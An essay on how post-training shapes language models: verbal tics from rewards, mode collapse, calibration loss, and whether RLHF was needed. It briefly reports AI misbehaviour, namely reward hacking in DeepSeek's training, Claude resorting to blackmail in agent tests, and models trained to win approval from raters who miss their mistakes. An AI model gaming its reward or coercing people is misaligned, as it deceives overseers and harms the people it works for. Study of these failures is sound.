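OpenAI's second investigation began after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

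Nobody was alarmed until GPT-5.4, which mentioned the creatures far more often. This time OpenAI noticed that the mentions clustered among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

That figure alone does not show that training was responsible, because the Nerdy system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might lead any chatbot to mention goblins. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave answers with these words higher scores in 76.2%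 of the datasets.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it still had to explain why goblins also appeared without that prompt. It tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. A habit learned under one prompt can spread to others, as Dierking and colleagues found when they trained models on cultural values.

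OpenAI describes the result as a feedback loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model that learns from them becomes still more inclined to use the word.

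The evidence for the first three steps is much stronger than a correlation between a personality and a word. OpenAI found a reward that favoured answers containing the word over other answers to the same task, so differences between tasks cannot explain the higher scores. The word also became more common during training, as Shapira and colleagues' theorem would predict for a behaviour that earns higher scores.

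This was not a controlled experiment, because OpenAI did not train a version without the Nerdy reward. It also did not report how large the differences in score were. Another reward for playfulness could have made the model mention goblins more often both with and without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI's audit did not find one. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, but the drop shows the effect of the prompt rather than the reward, because OpenAI stopped using the prompt without changing the trained model.

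The evidence for the last two steps comes from a search of the SFT data for the next model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did after OpenAI retired Nerdy. The reused answers are a plausible cause, but OpenAI didn't report a training run without those examples, and GPT-5.5 had started training before the company traced the problem to the Nerdy reward.

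If the loop worked as OpenAI thinks, an outsider who tested GPT-5.5 after each training stage might have blamed SFT for a habit that began with the reward used to train an earlier model.

OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins. Nothing in the investigation suggests that a different training objective would have prevented them. DPO, for example, would also have favoured goblins if OpenAI had used the same reward to choose the preferred answers.

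### The wrong culprit in text-davinci-002

People without access to a model's training records can easily blame the wrong method for its behaviour. In 2022, a researcher who writes as Janus described repetitive behaviour in text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked whether bugs are real, it almost always replied that there was no one answer, and it often gave each successive token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. The older base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42.

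Janus also rewrote parts of the answer about bugs and let the model continue. The model usually adapted to the change for a while, then returned to nearly the same ending. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, did not restore the variety. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense.

Janus originally titled the post "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". The title is now *Mysteries of mode collapse*, and a correction at the top states that, according to several credible sources, text-davinci-002 "was not trained with RLHF". The observations still hold, but the explanation in the original title was wrong. Janus had discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none had questioned the premise. The RLHF explanation was attractive because pretraining rewards a model for matching the full spread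 of possible text, while reinforcement learning was known to reduce variety.

*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which OpenAI published in January 2022, introduced the InstructGPT models and described how OpenAI had trained them with RLHF. According to a footnote, the versions available to customers used the same human feedback data but "a similar but slightly different training method". Readers still assumed that the commercial models had been trained in the same way as the research models, because they had the same name.

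OpenAI later explained the difference in an index of its models. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* summarises the explanation: OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model-written answers that had received high scores, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with PPO against a reward model.

Even with this correction, human feedback may still have contributed to text-davinci-002's behaviour. People's ratings helped decide which answers the model was trained to imitate, and this kind of fine-tuning can have much the same effect as RLHF. If RLHF-trained models wrote some of those answers, text-davinci-002 may also have picked up their tendencies. The comparison with davinci was also flawed because OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 on a newer base model, so some of the differences could have arisen before post-training.

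It also doesn't show that RLHF leaves variety intact. Janus also recounts a story from Paul Christiano, who led the early work on learning from human preferences, about a model that OpenAI had accidentally overtrained on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model ended up writing about a wedding party. Both reinforcement learning and SFT can narrow a model's output, as the losses of variety in Kirk and colleagues' models and in Olmo 3 also suggest. Narrow output in a finished chatbot is therefore little evidence of how the developer trained it.

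### GPT-4's confidence

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated on multiple-choice questions from an exam benchmark called MMLU, and that post-training made it significantly less so. Confidence here is the probability that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, not a percentage that it stated in its answer.

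Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain the damage to calibration, since the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried. Post-training also made GPT-4 much better at rejecting common misconceptions. But OpenAI did not say which part of post-training had damaged calibration, and outsiders could not check because OpenAI never released the base model.

The formulas for the ideal policies suggest how this could happen. Suppose that on one kind of question a model gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1, and that each answer is right that often. Training then rewards right answers with 1 and wrong answers with 0. If the model cannot tell these questions apart, its expected rewards are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives A 97% of the time, although A is still right only 60% of the time. SFT on the correct answers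 would leave the probabilities unchanged, because A would make up 60% of the examples.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) generalise this argument in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, it could lower its prediction loss by giving less probability to its top answers on those questions. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss, and conjecture that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. RLHF and DPO optimise different objectives, so they don't protect against miscalibration in this way.

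To measure calibration on open-ended questions, the team sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version. Base models also became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, so post-training was not the only influence.

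### Calibration in newer models

More recent studies of open models confirm that calibration often worsens, but they don't attribute all of this to preference training. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the Huang who studied when sycophancy develops) tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. In five pairs of models, the post-trained version gave 10 to 35 times as many confident wrong answers as its base. Part of this increase came from the chat format, since the ratio was between 4 and 14 when three post-trained models received the same plain prompts as their bases.

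The team also tested Tülu 3 after each stage of training. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Verifiable rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors rose almost fourteenfold and confident correct answers nearly quadrupled, so a user who relied on the model's confidence would have been wrong about three times as often as with the base model. The 13% error rate among confident answers is less alarming than the 0.95 threshold makes it look, because the threshold applies to the average token. The answers were about three tokens long, and a three-token answer can pass with an overall probability of only 0.95³ ≈ 0.86.

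Every stage made the problem worse, including SFT, which in theory should preserve calibration. But the theory only covers questions like those in the training data, and the test questions were mostly about obscure facts. SFT datasets also tend to contain only one answer per prompt, which encourages overconfidence. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that SFT can damage calibration. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence in each example answer, reduced the damage with little loss of accuracy.

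SFT does better in experiments that train one model in several ways on the same tasks. These usually report the *expected calibration error*, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

where group $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $N$ answers. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), SFT brought a small Qwen3 model's error down to 0.034, while DPO and reinforcement learning left it overconfident. Qwen's developers had already put that model through reinforcement learning, so the result suggests that later SFT can repair the damage. But the training data covered the same benchmarks as the tests, which is where SFT should do best.

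*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports the same trade-off on unfamiliar data too. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did, but the model stayed overconfident. The starting model's sampled answers almost always showed high confidence in the final decision, so reinforcement learning had no suitably cautious answers to reward.

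For models that reason at length, the training method that gives the most useful confidence depends on when one measures it. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one Qwen 2.5 model on the same mathematics problems using different methods. Before the reinforcement learning model began to reason, its confidence was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve, scoring 0.32 on a measure where a random guess would score 0.5. The SFT model scored 0.53. Once the reinforcement learning model had finished reasoning, however, its confidence was the most useful. Taking a majority vote among only the most confident tenth of its attempts, instead of all of them, raised its accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered the SFT model's accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%.

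Overconfidence may persist partly because developers have little incentive to remove it. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Changing the training objective can reduce overconfidence. Huang and colleagues limited how far DPO could widen the gap between two answers, with a tighter limit where the model was uncertain. Over repeated passes through the data, this cut Mistral 7B's confident errors by up to 35% compared with standard DPO, without lowering its scores on general reasoning. The limit is designed to take effect only in long training runs, so it would probably change little in a short one.

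## Assistants built without preference training, and the dispute over whether RLHF was needed

If developers can build a good assistant without preference training, that training isn't necessary for whatever the assistant does well. The four best-known examples date from 2021 to early 2025. Newer models perform far better, so these examples matter mainly as history and as evidence about what causes an assistant's behaviour. They also depend on RLHF more than they appear to. A model that never trains on preferences can still copy a preference-trained model's answers or style, or score well because a preference-trained model judged it.

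### A prompt instead of training

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues gave base models of up to 52 billion parameters a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written the prompt without tuning it on any test. The models continued the document by answering the next user in the same manner.

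None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. The prompt also made their text less toxic. When the text they had to continue was already toxic, the prompt reduced toxicity more in larger models than in smaller ones.

A long prompt takes up space and computation in every conversation, so the team trained its effect into the model, a technique called *context distillation*. If $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training, the loss is

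$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_0(x \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\bigr).$$

The new model learns to give each text the probability that the original model gave it when the prompt came before it. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would have a different effect. If the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, the original model predicts 64 next, and the distilled model learns to predict 64 without being given the list. A model fine-tuned on the list learns only that such lists are common.

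Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, so distillation lost little. On two programming tests, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The study did not compare any of these models with one trained by RLHF, so its results cannot show that prompting worked as well.

The prompted model from Askell and colleagues is still the cleanest of the four examples, because people wrote the prompt and judged the conversations a year before ChatGPT existed. Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have limits, since a model can imitate an honest assistant without being honest about itself. For example, a prompted model might imply that it can book a flight because an assistant in a similar text could.

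### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA into an assistant with SFT on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 65% of the time against OpenAI's text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF, so an assistant trained without RLHF could match one trained with it. But LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different base models, and the comparison can't show what RLHF would have added to LIMA.

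LIMA was weaker on safety and in conversation. Only 13 of its training examples dealt with harmful requests, and it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts. When a user planned to drug a neighbour's barking dog, it suggested a medicine and gave guidelines for using it. The training data also contained no multi-turn conversations, and LIMA failed in 15 of 42 turns across ten test chats. Adding 30 such conversations to the data cut this to 1 failure in 46 turns. The model had presumably learned most of its conversational ability during pretraining.

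LIMA used neither preference training nor answers written by a chatbot, but it still benefited from people's judgements of which answers were better. Its Stack Exchange answers were the top-voted replies to popular questions, and its stories were chosen from among the most upvoted on Reddit. Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model on Stack Exchange answers chosen without their filters for quality and style, and it scored half a point lower on a six-point scale than the same model trained on filtered answers.

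The team built LIMA to test what it called the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which format to use with users. The team took the results as strong support for the hypothesis.

### URIAL's borrowed style

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) returned to prompting with a method called URIAL, which puts general instructions and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in total, before the user's question. OpenAI's models scored the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The table gives the average scores.

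| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Developer's chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

URIAL did better than the chat versions of the two stronger base models, but it was weak at mathematics and programming. With URIAL, Llama 2 7B scored 4.29 for safety, compared with 5.00 for its RLHF version. Using eight examples instead of three raised the safety score to 4.97 but lowered the model's other scores.

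URIAL relied more on preference-trained models than the other systems did. Its example answers imitate the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary. Lin and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT had learned to write lists from human feedback. They adapted URIAL's general instructions from Llama 2's chat version, and the models that judged the answers were also preference-trained. People agreed with the judges' comparisons 87.8% of the time, so the scores don't just reflect a model's bias toward its own style. But URIAL shows that a prompt can reproduce an RLHF model's style once someone has seen it, which is easier than discovering that style.

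The same team took answers written by Llama 2's chat version and checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position. The two models had the same first choice 77.7% of the time, and most of the differences involved style, disclaimers or refusals. The comparison makes post-training look more superficial than it is, because the base model was continuing an answer that the chat model had already started. In three pairs of base and chat models, the chat version's token fell outside the base model's top three choices at 5 to 7% of positions. That is 10 to 14 places in a 200-token answer, and one early word can decide whether the model refuses.

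### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained without example answers or preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek started from its base model, V3-Base, and had it answer each mathematics, programming or logic question 16 times. A program rewarded correct answers and the required format. Each answer's score was its reward minus the average of the 16 rewards, divided by their standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right and the format rewards are equal, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.001), and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so training did little to keep the model close to its starting point.

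R1-Zero matched strong reasoning models of its time on mathematics and science, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. It was also limited in writing and in answering open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, from the same base in four stages. The first stage was SFT on thousands of readable examples, and the second was reinforcement learning for reasoning, with a reward for keeping to one language. The third was a larger round of SFT, and the fourth was reinforcement learning that included preference rewards.

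| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Answers preferred by an AI judge (AlpacaEval) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |

R1-Zero reached its level in mathematics without preference training. R1 had most of its advantage in following instructions after the first round of SFT, but its largest gain in the AI judge's scores came in the last stage. That stage also included other rewards, so preferences may not account for all of that gain. DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because longer training with them led to reward hacking. The helpfulness reward was based on judgements by DeepSeek's own V3 model.

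Even R1-Zero was not fully independent of preference-trained models. DeepSeek found that some web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that similar exposure cannot be ruled out for other recent base models, such as Llama and Mistral.

### Does post-training add abilities or select them?

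Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) have since tested the superficial alignment hypothesis more carefully in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They measured how much information it takes to bring a model to a given score by looking for the shortest program that would do it. A program could contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of added weights, but the model's own weights did not count towards the program's length.

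The base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of school mathematics problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program that small could hardly teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have had the ability. The main experiments used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before Olmo 3's developers added instruction data.

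However, post-training did more than make abilities easier to reach. The best score the researchers could get from SmolLM3's base model was 58.4%, using a program of about 6 gigabytes, while the post-trained version scored 82.8%. This gap is hard to interpret because SmolLM3's post-training included the training data for this test, and because a better program for the base model may exist.

The usual test for reinforcement learning is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A base model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it within 100. If training raises its success rate to 50%, the model is far more useful, but it can't solve anything new. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Yue and colleagues (2025) in which base models caught up with their trained versions when both had many attempts. The paper tests one trained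 model and its base on hard competition problems, and attributes the gain to a few decisions that the base model would not make.

The R1-Zero method makes it difficult to teach a model to solve problems that the base model almost never solves. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 98% of groups of 16 attempts contain no correct answer. Every answer in such a group gets the same accuracy reward, so the model can't learn from the group how to solve the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this criticism of standard training, but argues that presenting problems in a planned order, called a curriculum, can extend the range of problems a model can solve. How much reinforcement learning adds may therefore depend on how developers use it.

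The assistant's character also seems to come partly from pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the activations of two post-trained models that corresponds to behaving like an assistant. When the researchers added this direction to the activations of the base models, those models tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people. The direction became associated with being an AI during post-training.

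Other results show why the word "superficial" can be misleading. In *Represented but misread* (2026), post-training largely preserved a model's internal representation of a text but changed how the model used it to answer a question. The change involved weights in early layers and affected the quality of the model's judgements as well as their format. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), six of eight base models scored zero on a test of using software tools until the researchers added a simple program to explain and handle the format. The other two, from the Qwen3.5 family, could already produce usable tool calls, which suggests that some recent base models have already had some training as assistants.

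### Christiano's defence of RLHF research

The dispute over whether RLHF was needed is partly about what it did for safety. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was for people to evaluate its actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He expected problems when consequences were hard to evaluate, or when an AI behaved well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But he argued that researchers needed a working basic method before they could study these problems.

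More ambitious proposals use the same parts. In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides to help a person judge, and in *recursive reward modelling*, AIs help people evaluate other AIs. Both need a way to train a model on an expensive judge's verdicts, and RLHF provides one.

Christiano conceded that this argument was weaker on timing than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and was off by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

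### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Critics replied that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so hastened the development of dangerous systems. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion. Christiano answered that ChatGPT also had a better base model and a free, convenient interface, and that SFT on good conversations would have had a similar effect.

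Christiano and Habryka's estimates were closer than their argument suggests. Christiano guessed that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka put the release's effect at 8 to 16 weeks. Both were informal guesses, and RLHF would account for only part of either figure.

Each side cited a real system. Christiano saw only a modest difference between text-davinci-002 and its RLHF-trained successor, text-davinci-003. But OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 partly on highly rated answers, so both models had been trained with human feedback. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a model that was trained without RLHF and wasn't commercially viable. He was relying on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Someone also replied that poor training was to blame, because Sydney repeated itself more than earlier models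 trained without RLHF.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. LIMA and URIAL showed that imitation and prompting could come close to RLHF on ordinary questions, as Christiano had suggested. But preference training still made assistants more popular. Lambert cites Starling Beta, which started from another group's chat model and rose ten places on Chatbot Arena after training with a reward model and PPO. He also objects to dismissing such gains as "just style", because style affects how useful and enjoyable an answer is. None of this evidence shows how fast ChatGPT would have spread without RLHF.

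Preference training may have improved models' answers to hard questions as well as their manners. In a passage quoted by Interconnects, Meta reported that Llama 3 sometimes produced the right reasoning for a hard question but could not select it, and that preference training taught it to choose correctly. If so, RLHF made the model more capable in practice, even though the ability came from pretraining.

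### Hidden problems and limited judges

Another objection is that RLHF hides a model's problems behind polite behaviour, which leaves developers less motivated to fix them. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and can use RLHF to create realistic examples of failure by training against a weak judge. Wen and colleagues later did roughly this when they trained models to win the approval of people who could miss the models' mistakes. But the critics also have support from Anthropic's tests, in which Claude's safety training worked well in chats yet did not stop it from resorting to blackmail in agent tasks.

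Some critics preferred to prompt a base model because they thought its answers stay closer to a realistic picture of the world. Christiano replied that most of the changes they disliked came from SFT, and that he saw no reason why predicting human demonstrators should be less safe than predicting internet text. Olmo 3's loss of variety after SFT supports his first point but doesn't settle which approach is safer.

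The most serious objection concerns tasks that people cannot judge. A developer can fix careless ratings by hiring better raters, but if nobody can tell whether a large program or a strategic plan is sound, more ratings only measure how sound the work looks. Christiano agreed that simple RLHF would struggle with such tasks, but he and the critics disagreed about whether RLHF was a useful first step towards a solution or a distraction from finding one.

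Developers have since found ways around some of these limits. Verifiable rewards don't require a person to follow a proof or a program. Constitutional AI kept RLHF's training process but replaced the raters who judged harm, which fits Christiano's claim that later methods would reuse parts of RLHF. But DeepSeek acknowledges that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that policies learn to exploit a model that judges them. There is still no evidence from either approach that people can oversee work they don't understand.

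### Three alternatives to RLHF

Whether RLHF was needed depends on what developers would have used instead.

By 2023, a strong base model with a good prompt could have answered everyday questions well without post-training. Askell and colleagues wrote their prompt before ChatGPT existed, so a polite assistant did not depend on RLHF having come first. The evidence doesn't extend to reliable refusals, long agent tasks or difficult mathematics, where prompted models were weak or untested.

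LIMA makes it likely that SFT alone would have produced a useful chatbot, though perhaps a less popular one. Raters preferred InstructGPT to a version trained from the same base model with SFT only. Askell and colleagues found that models trained on comparisons were much better than models trained by imitation at recognising the better answer when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries, but had little advantage when answers were simply right or wrong, as with code that must pass a test. This supports using preferences for open-ended writing, although a model that can recognise a good answer can't necessarily produce one. Current assistants trained only with SFT are a poor test of whether SFT alone is enough, because they often learned from examples written by preference-trained models.

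R1-Zero is strong evidence that a model can learn to reason well without human preferences, at least where a program can check its answers, but it doesn't show that rewards from such checks produce a pleasant assistant. Olmo 3's models trained only on verifiable rewards wrote no better stories than their base model, and DeepSeek added examples and preferences to make R1 readable and helpful. AI judges could supply those preferences, as they did for R1 and in Lee and colleagues' experiments, so developers could have done without most human raters. But developers would still have needed some way to judge which answers were better, and the AI judges had learned to do that largely from people.
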